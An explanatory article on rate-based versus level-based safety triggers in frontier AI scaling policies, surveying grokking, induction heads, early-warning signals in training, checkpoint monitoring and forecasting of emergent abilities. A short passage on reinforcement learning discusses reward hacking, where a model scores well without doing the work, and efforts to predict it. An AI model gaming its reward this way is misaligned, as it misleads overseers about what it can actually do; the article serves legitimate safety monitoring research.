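# Safety triggers based on the speed of AI capability gains

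## What it means to trigger on speed rather than level

Most companies that build highly capable AI models have published a scaling policy, which states which safeguards or pauses apply as their models become more capable. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. By December 2025, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that designs tests for dangerous AI capabilities, had listed twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

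Most of the rules in these policies are level triggers. A level trigger requires action when a measure of capability reaches a fixed value, whether that takes a month or five years. A rate trigger requires action when capability rises faster than a stated speed, or faster than predicted. If a model improved on its predecessor by three times the usual amount, a developer with a rate trigger might have to stop and investigate it, even if it was still far from dangerous.

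### How a scaling policy works

A typical policy starts from a capability threshold, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines as a capability, set in advance, that calls for additional safety measures. Common examples are helping a novice make a biological weapon, automating cyberattacks and automating AI research itself. The developer then runs tests, called evaluations, to estimate how close a model is to the threshold. If the model has reached it, or the developer cannot rule that out, the policy requires a safeguard that fits the danger, such as filters against harmful requests, better protection against theft of the model, or a halt until such measures exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these arrangements "if-then commitments".

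Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached this level. It tightened isolation and monitoring, and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements. The Critical threshold does not take into account how quickly a model gained the skill.

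The policies differ in how firmly they bind developers. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic later dropped a commitment to pause if the required safeguards were not ready, in the February 2026 version of its policy.

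Level thresholds became the usual form of trigger partly because people who disagree about the future can still agree on them. Disputes over AI policy often come down to how fast people expect AI to advance, and Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, argued that level thresholds let them "sidestep that debate". Someone who thinks dangerous capabilities are decades away gives up nothing by signing, since they don't expect the rule to apply until then. A rate trigger lacks this advantage because the parties must first agree on what normal progress looks like. A level threshold also helps the developer choose a safeguard. For example, if the worry is a novice with a biological weapon, the developer knows which requests to block. The developer can't work that out from a gain of 20 points a year on some index.

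### Four rules in symbols

Let C be a measured capability. It could be a capability index, which is one score fitted to many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI. It could also be a time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability. Write s for the recent slope, the gain divided by the time over which it came:

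s = (C_new − C_old) / (t_new − t_old)

- **Level rule:** act if C ≥ L, where L is a fixed limit.
- **Rate rule:** act if s > r, where r is a fixed speed.
- **Acceleration rule:** act if s > k × s₀, where s₀ is the past slope and k is a multiple such as 2.
- **Surprise rule:** act if C − F > m, where F is a forecast that someone wrote down beforehand and m is the margin of error.

The rate, acceleration and surprise rules are all rate triggers, but they need different evidence. The level rule needs only one good measurement. A rate rule needs two, an acceleration rule also needs a history of earlier measurements, and a surprise rule's reliability depends on how accurate its forecast is.

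The past slope s₀ is the baseline, the curve or past rate against which a new gain is measured. If s₀ is constant, the acceleration rule is a rate rule with r set at k × s₀. If s₀ moves with recent progress, the rule can miss steady acceleration. Suppose the slope grows by half every year. A twofold rule that looks back one year never fires, because each year's progress is only 1.5 times as fast as the last, even though after five years capability is climbing more than seven times as fast as at the start. For this reason, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) takes its baseline from a fixed period.

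Their own rule, meant for AI that speeds up AI research, sets k at 5 over a window of at least three months. They tried it on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 145 in November 2025, and 134 days later Mythos scored about 161. The minimum window excludes Opus 4.6, which came out only two months before Mythos. The slope from Opus 4.5 to Mythos is about 43.6 points a year, compared with 16.4 between two earlier Claude models. The ratio is 2.66, which is too low to trigger the rule with k at 5 but would have triggered it with k at 2.

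Whether a rate trigger fires also depends on the units it uses. If a time horizon doubles every six months, the gain in hours grows each year, so a rate trigger set in hours will eventually fire even though the doubling time hasn't changed. Anterola and colleagues suggest taking the logarithm of any score that grows exponentially, which turns steady doubling into a straight line.

A surprise rule can give a different result from the other two. A developer that trains a model with ten times the usual computation may forecast a large gain and get it, in which case the slope is steep but the surprise rule doesn't fire. If the developer forecasts a plateau and progress continues at its usual rate, the surprise rule fires even though the slope is ordinary.

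Two events can set off a rate trigger. A jump is a gain much larger than the earlier curve predicted, over a short stretch of training, computation or time. An acceleration is a lasting increase in the slope. How well a rule can distinguish them depends on the length of the window over which it measures the slope. If a curve that normally rises 16 points a year also has a single jump of 8 points, the measured slope doubles to 32 points a year over a six-month window, but rises only to 24 over a full year. A short window is therefore better for detecting jumps, but its measurements are noisier.

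### Three horizontal axes

The t in these formulas can stand for something other than time. People call gains "sudden" on three different horizontal axes, and switching between axes without saying so causes a good deal of confusion.

Within one training run, the axis is the number of training steps. Developers watch the pretraining loss most closely. This is a base model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) of unseen text, and some papers report it as log-perplexity. The best-known abrupt change on this axis is grokking, a sudden rise in accuracy on unseen examples long after the network has memorised its training examples. Researchers often call such an event a phase transition, a term borrowed from physics for an abrupt change in what a network computes as training or scale increases smoothly. They also look for progress measures, which are quantities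 that change steadily before a visible jump and so may warn of it.

From one model to the next, capability gains are measured against scale, which developers often express as effective compute, meaning training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. An emergent ability is a jump in performance as scale increases, from near chance in smaller models to well above chance in larger ones. Across models and companies, gains are measured against calendar time, with each model plotted at its release date.

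A jump on one axis can disappear on another, and averaging can hide it even on the same axis. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) follows the loss on individual tokens in their contexts through training, and releases a million of these trajectories. The loss on a token typically falls in one localised drop, but the drops come at widely different stages, so their sum is a smooth curve. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) makes the same argument about the learning of concepts. An alarm on the overall loss would miss all of these events, though most of them are too small to matter for safety.

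Comparing finished models can also miss jumps that happen during training. If two successive models both grok the same skill midway through training, the comparison shows no change in that skill. Slow scaling can also make a jump look gradual on a calendar. If an ability emerges over half an order of magnitude of effective compute, a developer that needs four years per order of magnitude will see it emerge over two years. The reverse case is probably more worrying for policy. Every new model may perform exactly as its effective compute predicted, while the developer scales up effective compute twice as fast as before. The scale curve then shows nothing unusual, but the slope of the calendar curve doubles.

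Scaling policies have combined triggers based on scale with triggers based on calendar time. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which METR quotes, called for a comprehensive new assessment after a fourfold gain in effective compute on risk-relevant tests, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements.

### The case for speed

The response time is the time needed to evaluate a model and put the required safeguards in place, and recent experience suggests that it is weeks or months. Eleven days after the Astra announcement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of workloads were still on hold until they met the new security standard. Following that finding and a separate security incident, the company had also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its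 largest planned run was still waiting. Evaluation can take longer than engineering. Anthropic (2026) supported a laboratory trial on biological risk and found that more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish.

Suppose a developer tests its model every six months, needs three more months to install safeguards, and finds the model 15 points below the limit. If capability rises 16 points a year, the model gains 12 points in those nine months and stays below the limit. At 44 points a year, it gains 33. The level trigger still fires at the next test, but the model is already 7 points over the limit, and it is 18 points over by the time the safeguards are installed.

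Developers know this and leave a buffer. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets alert thresholds below the critical capability levels, to warn the company if a model might reach one of those levels before its next full assessment. The company may test more often or move the alert thresholds if "the rate of progress" makes the buffer too small. Every such buffer depends on an assumption about speed, and a rate trigger makes that assumption explicit.

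The assumption can be weak. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold scaling buffer between evaluations. In a 2024 compliance review, available on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the company conceded that its techniques could not give confident predictions of this kind, and that in one domain it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It judged the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. A large surprise is direct evidence against that reasoning, and it leaves the developer without grounds for predicting the next model's capabilities, whatever the new model's level.

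Very fast progress could undermine parts of a scaling policy other than the test schedule. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) notes that outside reviewers need time to examine a decision, staff need time to discover risks that nobody is testing for, and whistleblowers need time to speak up. The concern is greatest for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. For this risk, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress instead of at a level of capability. Anterola and colleagues add that faster progress may deserve a response whatever its cause, since it also brings biological and cyber risks closer.

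### The case for level

Harm depends on what a model can do. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) accordingly defines "tripwire" capabilities as those that could pose serious catastrophic risks and would therefore call for strong and possibly costly measures. A model that doubles its score in primary-school arithmetic within a month threatens nobody, and a developer that halts work over it does so needlessly. Missing slow progress is a more serious problem. A model series that gains the same small amount of biological skill every year may eventually be able to guide a novice in making a weapon without ever setting off a trigger based on speed.

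Rate triggers are also inevitably late. Calculating a slope takes at least two measurements, so there is a detection delay between a real change in the curve and the alarm. Anterola and colleagues describe a further lag in AI research. A new model's gain over its predecessor was made before the new model could contribute to the research, so the measured slope misses whatever acceleration that model will cause. They also note that a developer could stay under the threshold by postponing a release, which lengthens the interval between releases and flattens the slope without making the model any weaker.

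Forethought argues for acting on speed but does not rely on it alone. Its danger point is AI that triples the pace of software progress, and its warning sign is a doubling. If acceleration comes suddenly, there is little time between the two, so the proposal adds a level trigger, which tests whether AI can carry out many research tasks on its own. The argument for speed therefore seems to support adding rate triggers to level triggers, but gives little support to replacing them.

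### Four invented models

The table illustrates the differences using a limit L of 100 points, a rate limit r of 25 points a year, a k of 2 and a margin m of 5 points. Each model appears six months after its predecessor, and each forecast extends the past slope.

| Model | Old score → new score | Slope per year | Past slope | Forecast | Rules that fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash (low, slow) | 40 → 44 | 8 | 8 | 44 | None |
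| Birch (low, fast) | 40 → 58 | 36 | 10 | 45 | Rate, acceleration, surprise |
| Cedar (high, slow) | 97 → 101 | 8 | 8 | 101 | Level |
| Dogwood (high, fast) | 90 → 108 | 36 | 30 | 105 | Level, rate |

Birch sets off three alarms, though it can do no serious harm. The alarms are still informative because the remaining 42 points will take 14 months at the new pace, instead of more than four years at the old one. Cedar crosses the limit exactly on schedule, and only the level rule catches it.

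Dogwood passes the limit between two tests, so the level rule fires only when the model is 8 points over. The acceleration and surprise rules don't fire, because progress was already fast and the forecast allowed for it. If the past slope had been 10 instead of 30, all four rules would have fired. The plain rate rule does best here, because it would have fired on Dogwood's predecessor, whose slope of 30 was above the threshold of 25, when that model was still 10 points below the limit. But it would have raised the same alarm for Birch, although the predecessor had four months left at its current pace and Birch has 14. Distinguishing them requires a rule that divides the distance to the limit by the slope.

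## Sudden gains inside a training run and the signs that precede them

A developer training a large model saves copies of it, called checkpoints, and can test each one. If a skill can go from absent to reliable between two checkpoints, last week's test results are a poor guide to this week's model, and any trigger that relies on them will fire late. The developer would have more warning if something else in the network changed first. Researchers have looked for such early signs mostly in networks small enough to analyze completely, and the case they understand best is grokking.

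### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*. They trained tiny transformers, with about 400,000 parameters, to fill in tables of arithmetic. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models. In the best-known run, the network learned division modulo 97, where the numbers start again from 0 after 96, much as hours do on a clock. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol. The researchers trained it on half of the table and tested it on the rest.

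The network answered nearly all of the half of the examples used for training correctly in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalising until about step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to get nearly every answer right. The loss was even more misleading than the accuracy, because it rose on unseen examples between roughly step 100 and step 100,000, and anyone watching it would have concluded that further training was doing harm.

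The length of the delay depends heavily on the training setup. The researchers made the million-step run deliberately extreme by turning off weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In their other experiments, weight decay more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most other adjustments they tried. On a related task, composing permutations of five objects, the network trained on 25 to 30% of the table, and within that range, removing one percentage point of data lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50%. With plenty of data, accuracy on seen and unseen examples rose nearly together.

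Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) used a theory of how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights to induce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic tasks. Grokking's relevance to large language models is less clear. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that almost all the examples come from narrow, closed tasks. Pretraining uses far more data and passes over it far fewer times, and nobody has shown that the numbers from grokking experiments apply to it. Grokking is useful for thinking about triggers because researchers know in detail what the network was doing while its test score stayed flat.

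### Inside the plateau

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113. The network saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs in each epoch, meaning one pass over the training data, and after about 10,000 epochs its accuracy on the remaining pairs climbed to nearly 100%. The researchers then worked out from its weights how the finished network does the addition. It treats each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding rotations:

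1. The input layer converts a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k sets the frequency.
2. The middle layers combine these values using the school identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every candidate answer c, the output layer computes cos(w(a+b−c)) and adds up the results for five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

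Suppose a is 50 and b is 80. Their sum is 130, which wraps round to 17. For the candidate c = 17, a+b−c is exactly 113, so every cosine completes a whole number of turns and equals 1. If the five frequencies count equally, the total is 5. For c = 18, the cosines are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which total about −2. The network picks the candidate with the highest total. As a check, the researchers deleted the five frequencies from the network's output, and performance fell to chance. When they deleted the other 95% of frequencies instead, performance improved slightly.

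Once they knew the circuit, they could measure how much of it had formed at any point in training. Their restricted loss is the network's loss when its output keeps only the five key frequencies, so it falls as the circuit becomes able to do the task alone. Their excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those five frequencies are removed. The removal should disrupt answers that come from the circuit but not memorised ones, which are spread over many frequencies. A rising excluded loss therefore means that the network is relying less on memory and more on the circuit.

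| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

The network had built its general method well before the test score moved. The sudden improvement came during cleanup, when weight decay removed the memorised answers that had been competing with that method. A surprise rule, which compares a score with a forecast, would not have fired on test loss until around epoch 9,400, but it could have fired thousands of epochs earlier on excluded loss.

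Weight decay can't fully explain grokking, since Power and colleagues observed it in a million-step run without weight decay. Nanda and colleagues saw grokking in their own networks only with weight decay or a similar constraint, but they cite work by Thilak and colleagues that attributes some cases to an instability in the training algorithm. They also concede that their measures don't predict when the transition will come. One of these measures, excluded loss, rises for 8,000 epochs without indicating when the test score will jump.

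### Induction heads in language models

Ordinary language models go through a comparable change early in pretraining. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens it uses to predict the next one. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a text has mentioned "the Dursleys" several times and the model reaches "Durs" again, the induction head makes "leys" more likely. It relies on another head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token into the token after it. The induction head uses this information to find where the current token last occurred and what came next.

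Olsson and colleagues measured the effect by comparing a model's loss on the 50th token of a text with its loss on the 500th. The difference shows how well the model uses the extra context, an ability called in-context learning. The difference stayed below 0.15 nats, a unit of loss based on natural logarithms, until the model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. It rose to roughly 0.4 nats by 5 billion tokens and stayed there for the rest of training. Before the change, a model gave the correct 500th token at most about 1.16 times the probability it gave the correct 50th, and afterwards about 1.5 times. For the large models, the whole change took place within perhaps the first 1 to 2% of training.

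Induction heads appeared in the same window as the gain in every model with more than one layer. There is good evidence that they caused the gain in small models. Removing the heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all in-context learning. When the researchers altered the architecture so that a single layer could form an induction head, one-layer models acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never developed, and deeper models acquired it sooner. For large models, the evidence is a correlation across only 15 snapshots per run.

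Unusually, this change was big enough to leave a visible bump in the overall training loss, the only one in the run. Olsson and colleagues point out that the emergence of a skill such as arithmetic would be too small to see on the same curve.

Unlike the addition circuit, induction heads showed no early signs. The scores that detect them rose together with the ability itself. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found the same timing in a small artificial task, where a measure of how strongly a head attends to the correct example rose just as the loss dropped. Finer measurements might still reveal earlier signs. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments by Singh and colleagues in which many heads developed induction-like behaviour gradually, and only their combined effect appeared suddenly.

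### Random timing

Induction heads form at about the same time in very different models, but a developer probably can't use one run to predict when narrower skills will appear in the next. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of open language models whose makers released 154 checkpoints from each run. They used ten runs at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), with each run starting from different random weights.

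The models were tested on four elementary tasks: copying a string, completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and naming the right person in a sentence where John gives something to Mary. A skill counted as acquired at the first checkpoint where the model's top prediction was the correct token. On the copying task, all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models tended to succeed earlier. But runs of the same size acquired the skill at widely different points in training, and some of the smaller models never did.

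Within each run, the probability that a model gave to the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Because probability is continuous, this jump cannot be an artefact of scoring answers as right or wrong.

To find the cause, the researchers compared the first checkpoint that could do a task with the one before it. They copied attention patterns from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, head by head, and kept the 16 heads that made the most difference. With those patterns in place, the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the missing performance. It evidently already contained most of what the task required and lacked only the right attention patterns. This is somewhat worrying for anyone who relies on test scores, because a checkpoint that fails completely may be one small change away from success. The method can't directly provide a warning,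 since the researchers needed the later checkpoint to know which patterns to insert.

The finding that timing is random has limits, because each result rests on a single prompt, and the moment of success varied between prompts even within one task and one model. The score on a benchmark with hundreds of questions would average over many such moments and rise more smoothly. This may explain why van der Wal and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Barez and colleagues, found that capabilities mostly emerge at similar stages across repeated runs, although some runs differed substantially. Baherwani and colleagues also caution that they tested only elementary skills, in models below a billion parameters.

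Their experiments with artificial data suggest that one reason for long waits is that longer inputs make the right attention pattern harder to find. In one task, the network only needed to look at a cell's immediate neighbours in the previous row. It learned smoothly with short rows but made no progress in 10,000 steps with rows of 512 cells. When the researchers biased its attention towards the correct cells, it learned almost at once. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar relationship for a simplified transformer. The time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length would make the wait about four times as long.

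A developer that lengthens its training texts or changes its data between runs should therefore expect skills to appear at different times. Baherwani and colleagues found that a short preliminary phase of training on artificial sequences tended to make some skills appear earlier, though they had only four runs. A surprise rule would need a forecast that gives a range of dates instead of a single one, and a wide range would weaken the alarm.

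### Attempts at early warning

An ideal warning sign would change well before the skill appears and would not require anyone to know in advance what the skill is. The closest example comes from *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, in which Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks to say whether the number of 1s in a few hidden positions of a string of bits is odd or even. A network that has found all but one of the relevant positions still does no better than chance, so its error stays near 50% for a long time and then drops suddenly.

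One might suppose that the network stumbles about until it hits on the answer, in which case no warning would be possible. Barak and colleagues found otherwise. In a million trials, no run finished much sooner than usual, as some lucky ones should have if the search were random. Their analysis shows that the very first adjustments to the weights already favour the relevant positions by a small margin, and that training amplifies this margin step by step. They could follow the amplification through a simple quantity, the largest change in any single weight since the start of training:

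ρ = max |w_now − w_start|

This quantity rose during the plateau and followed a different path than it did in training on pure noise. It can be calculated without knowing which positions matter.

The same paper proves that, for an idealised network and at least three relevant positions, almost all of the training time needed to reach zero error passes before the error falls from 50% to 49%. This share approaches 100% as the strings get longer. With four relevant positions, doubling the length of the string roughly halves the upper bound on the share of training that remains after that point. An alarm on the error rate, however sensitive, would therefore leave hardly any time to react.

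Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, looked for an early sign of grokking in the training loss. They trained transformers on arithmetic modulo 97 with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and measured how strongly the loss oscillated during the first 400 steps. The settings that produced characteristic oscillations were broadly those that led to grokking within 10,000 steps. In one example, the network memorised its training data before step 300 and generalised at about step 7,000, so the warning would have come about 6,600 steps before generalisation.

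The method needs no knowledge of the circuit, but it predicts only whether grokking will happen, not when. The evidence is also fairly loose. It is largely a resemblance between a map of early oscillations and a map of final accuracy, and high learning rates increased the oscillations without producing grokking. The researchers mainly wanted to save computing time by abandoning hopeless runs, where a false positive wastes some electricity. A safety trigger would have to meet a higher standard.

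A more ambitious proposal is the local learning coefficient, which comes from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory. It describes the shape of the loss around a network's current weights. Roughly, it measures how fast the volume of nearby weight settings with almost equally low loss shrinks as "almost" becomes stricter:

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

Here V(ε) is the volume in which the loss is within ε of the minimum, and λ is the coefficient. If λ is 2, halving ε leaves a quarter of the volume, and if λ is 10, it leaves about a thousandth. A low value means that many different weight settings perform equally well, which in this theory indicates a simpler solution. A change in λ during training may therefore reveal that the network has reorganised even if the loss has barely moved. Estimates of λ change at points that match known developments in transformers, such as the formation of particular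 attention structures. But researchers identified those matches after training had finished, and Barez and colleagues report that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition.

Early signs also appear in a few studies of networks trained on language. Chen and colleagues found that, in models that learn to fill in missing words, attention patterns reflecting grammar appeared before scores on a grammar test improved, and that suppressing these patterns delayed the improvement. Zucchet and colleagues saw circuits for recalling facts form during a plateau, before a rapid gain in factual knowledge. Barez and colleagues cite both as evidence that internal changes can come before visible ones.

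| Signal | How early it moves | Must the skill be known beforehand? | Tried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded loss (Nanda and colleagues) | About 8,000 epochs before the test loss drops | Yes, down to the exact circuit | One-layer transformer |
| Largest weight change (Barak and colleagues) | During the plateau | No | Small networks, strings of a few dozen bits |
| Early loss oscillations (Notsawo and colleagues) | Thousands of steps, but without a date | No | 400,000 parameters |
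| Local learning coefficient (Barez and colleagues) | No advance prediction so far | No | Transformers |
| Induction-head scores (Olsson and colleagues) | No lead observed | Yes | Up to 13 billion parameters |
| Task-specific attention patterns (Baherwani and colleagues) | No lead at a spacing of 1,000 steps | Yes | Up to 410 million parameters |

The long lead times all come from tiny networks on artificial tasks, and the two largest sets of models in the table showed none. This difference may be partly due to how often researchers examined the models. Nanda and colleagues could examine their network at any epoch, while Olsson and colleagues had 15 snapshots of each large model and would probably have missed a short lead. Still, no one has shown a long lead at a scale that would matter to a developer.

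### Known skills and unknown ones

Researchers designed most of these measures after they had understood the finished circuit, a weakness that more frequent checkpoints would not fix. Nanda and colleagues needed to know the five frequencies that the trained network used before they could calculate the restricted loss for earlier points in training. Barez and colleagues find that nearly all demonstrations of early warning are retrospective in this way, and conclude that such signals need tests on future events before anyone can rely on them.

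Forecasts exist for one narrow behaviour, the memorisation of training data. Biderman and colleagues tried to predict which passages a model would memorise, using smaller models and partly trained checkpoints from the same run. They argued that avoiding misses was most important, because a miss means training a full model that leaks the passage, while a false alarm wastes only a small trial run. But they knew exactly which behaviour they were looking for, and could test for it by checking whether the model reproduced the text.

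A developer can name the dangerous skills it worries about, such as finding flaws in software, and can write tests for them. But it lacks a description of the circuit behind each skill, which it would need to calculate the excluded loss. Nanda and colleagues obtained their description through a great deal of manual work on a network that only did addition. They acknowledge that larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks, and that their measures are specific to small networks on one task.

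Developers could get around this by studying a skill in a finished model and using the resulting measure on its successor. That could work where models reuse the same circuits, as they seem to do with induction heads. It would give early warning of a familiar skill forming in the next run, but not of a skill that no earlier model had, where a warning would be most valuable.

General measures such as the largest weight change and the local learning coefficient avoid the problem, but they can detect a change without identifying what changed. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) likewise found that as a 3.6-million-parameter model moved from fragments to whole words, its vocabulary statistics shifted in a way that its loss curve did not show. A large language model acquires a vast number of skills, nearly all harmless, so an alarm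 that responded to every internal change would go off constantly.

Methods that sort the changes by content may offer a middle way. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* groups training examples whose loss falls in the same way at the same time, which recovers concepts that nobody had listed beforehand. If a group of examples about laboratory methods suddenly improved together during a live run, the developer would at least know where to look. So far, though, researchers have used the method to find breakthroughs that have already happened, so it would help developers discover a jump sooner but would not warn them before it happened.

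### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Models can also gain skills suddenly after pretraining, during fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) or reinforcement learning (training in which the model earns rewards for good answers or completed tasks). Nanda and colleagues cite a study by McGrath and colleagues of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero picked up many human chess concepts between training steps 10,000 and 30,000, and rediscovered much of human opening theory between steps 25,000 and 60,000.

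The reward is the most obvious curve to watch during reinforcement learning, but a sudden rise in it is ambiguous. The model may have acquired a skill, or it may have found a way to score well without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Abahana and colleagues (2026), whose results Barez and colleagues report, distinguished the two by comparing the reward with an outside judgement of quality at successive checkpoints. The model is probably hacking if the reward rises while quality falls, whereas training has broken down if both fall.

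They also tried to predict reward hacking before it occurred, using signs such as the uncertainty of the reward model (the network that assigns the scores), how far the model being trained had drifted from its starting behaviour, and the variety of its answers. The predictor reached a ROC-AUC of 0.82, which means that it gives a random case that led to reward hacking a higher risk score than a random case that did not 82% of the time. The result is encouraging because the signs do not depend on a map of any circuit. However, it concerns a known failure, and a predictor of this accuracy would still make many mistakes if a developer used it at every checkpoint.

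Similar tools can track changes in a model's character during fine-tuning. A persona vector is a direction in a network's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as flattery or malice. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that movement along such a vector during fine-tuning correlates strongly with the change in behaviour, and that they could use the vector to identify harmful training data before fine-tuning. Researchers must again specify the trait before they can monitor it. None of these studies establishes how abruptly a dangerous skill could appear during reinforcement learning in a current language model.

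### What monitoring a large run would take

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) argues that developers should watch for the precursors of unsafe behaviour during training instead of repairing the finished model. The most practical way to do this today is to save checkpoints and run ordinary capability tests on them, which requires no special measure of the network's internals.

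How much protection this gives depends on timing. A skill that appears just after one tested checkpoint goes unnoticed until the next, and then for as long as the tests take:

longest detection delay = interval between tested checkpoints + duration of the tests

Suppose a run lasts 90 days, the developer tests a checkpoint every 6 days, and each round of tests takes 4 days. A new skill can then go undetected for up to 10 days, or a ninth of the run, while training continues. A warning sign that appears 10 days before the skill may not help, since the developer could learn of it only on the day the skill arrives. Testing every 3 days would cut the longest delay to 7 days, but it would also double the number of tests and so the opportunities for a false alarm, which a later section discusses.

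Checkpoints need to be closely spaced to show how a sudden change unfolds. Most of Pythia's are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens. Induction heads form over a window of about 2.5 billion tokens, so only one or two of these checkpoints would fall within it, enough to show that a change happened but not how.

Saving a checkpoint takes far fewer resources than testing it, so a developer can save many and test few. If a test shows an unexpected gain, the developer can go back and test the checkpoints saved since the previous test. Baherwani and colleagues located each gain by repeatedly halving the interval, which works as long as a model does not lose a skill once it has it. With 15 untested checkpoints between two tested ones, four extra tests are enough to find the first that has the skill. The developer can then test the checkpoints around it to see whether the gain was sudden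 or gradual. A developer could also schedule tests by the amount of computation used instead of by date, an option covered in the section on combined rules.

Deciding what to test is the harder problem. A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining is a base model, which has learned only to continue text. It may have the knowledge needed to pass a test and still fail, because it continues the question instead of answering it. Fine-tuning can bring out such hidden ability. According to Barez and colleagues, Snell and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning on a task makes the skill appear in less capable models than it otherwise would. A base checkpoint that scores at chance on a dangerous task could therefore do much better after a modest amount of extra training by the developer or someone who has stolen the weights.

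The score after fine-tuning is more relevant to safety than the score before it, and is likely to rise earlier. A developer that fine-tunes a copy of each tested checkpoint on the same examples, with the same settings, would get scores it can compare across checkpoints. If it switched to a better fine-tuning method partway through the run, the change in method would itself produce a jump in the scores. Fine-tuning adds to the cost and duration of each test, which lengthens the detection delay. A reasonable compromise might be to run quick tests on every base checkpoint and fine-tune only some of them, but the quick tests would miss the skills that fine-tuning brings out.

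Barez and colleagues describe how a developer could act on such monitoring. The developer chooses a quantity to track and decides in advance what range is acceptable and what to do if the model leaves it. If the model does leave that range, the developer goes back to an earlier checkpoint from before the breach, changes the data or the training method, and resumes training. The developer then tests again to make sure the skill does not return later in the run. Researchers have demonstrated individual steps of this procedure. For example, filtering out data on biological threats kept models of 6.9 billion parameters from acquiring the targeted knowledge. No one has published a system that carries out the whole procedure on a large model.

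## How far jumps between model generations can be forecast

A developer that tests checkpoints learns only about a model already in training. With a forecast made before the run, it could have safeguards ready when the model arrives, and a surprise rule can't work without a forecast. Developers can forecast pretraining loss well. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that scaling laws, which are formulas relating a model's loss to its size, data or training computation, have held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Particular skills are much harder to forecast. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how much of the difficulty comes from the models and how much from the way people score them.

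### Abilities that appear only in larger models

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right and one with 13 billion got 8%, but one with 175 billion got 80%. Extending a straight line through the first two results, with model size on a logarithmic scale, would have given a forecast of about 32% for the largest model.

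A flat curve can also lead forecasters to expect no improvement. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance without a major change in architecture, using about eight times as much training computation as GPT-3.

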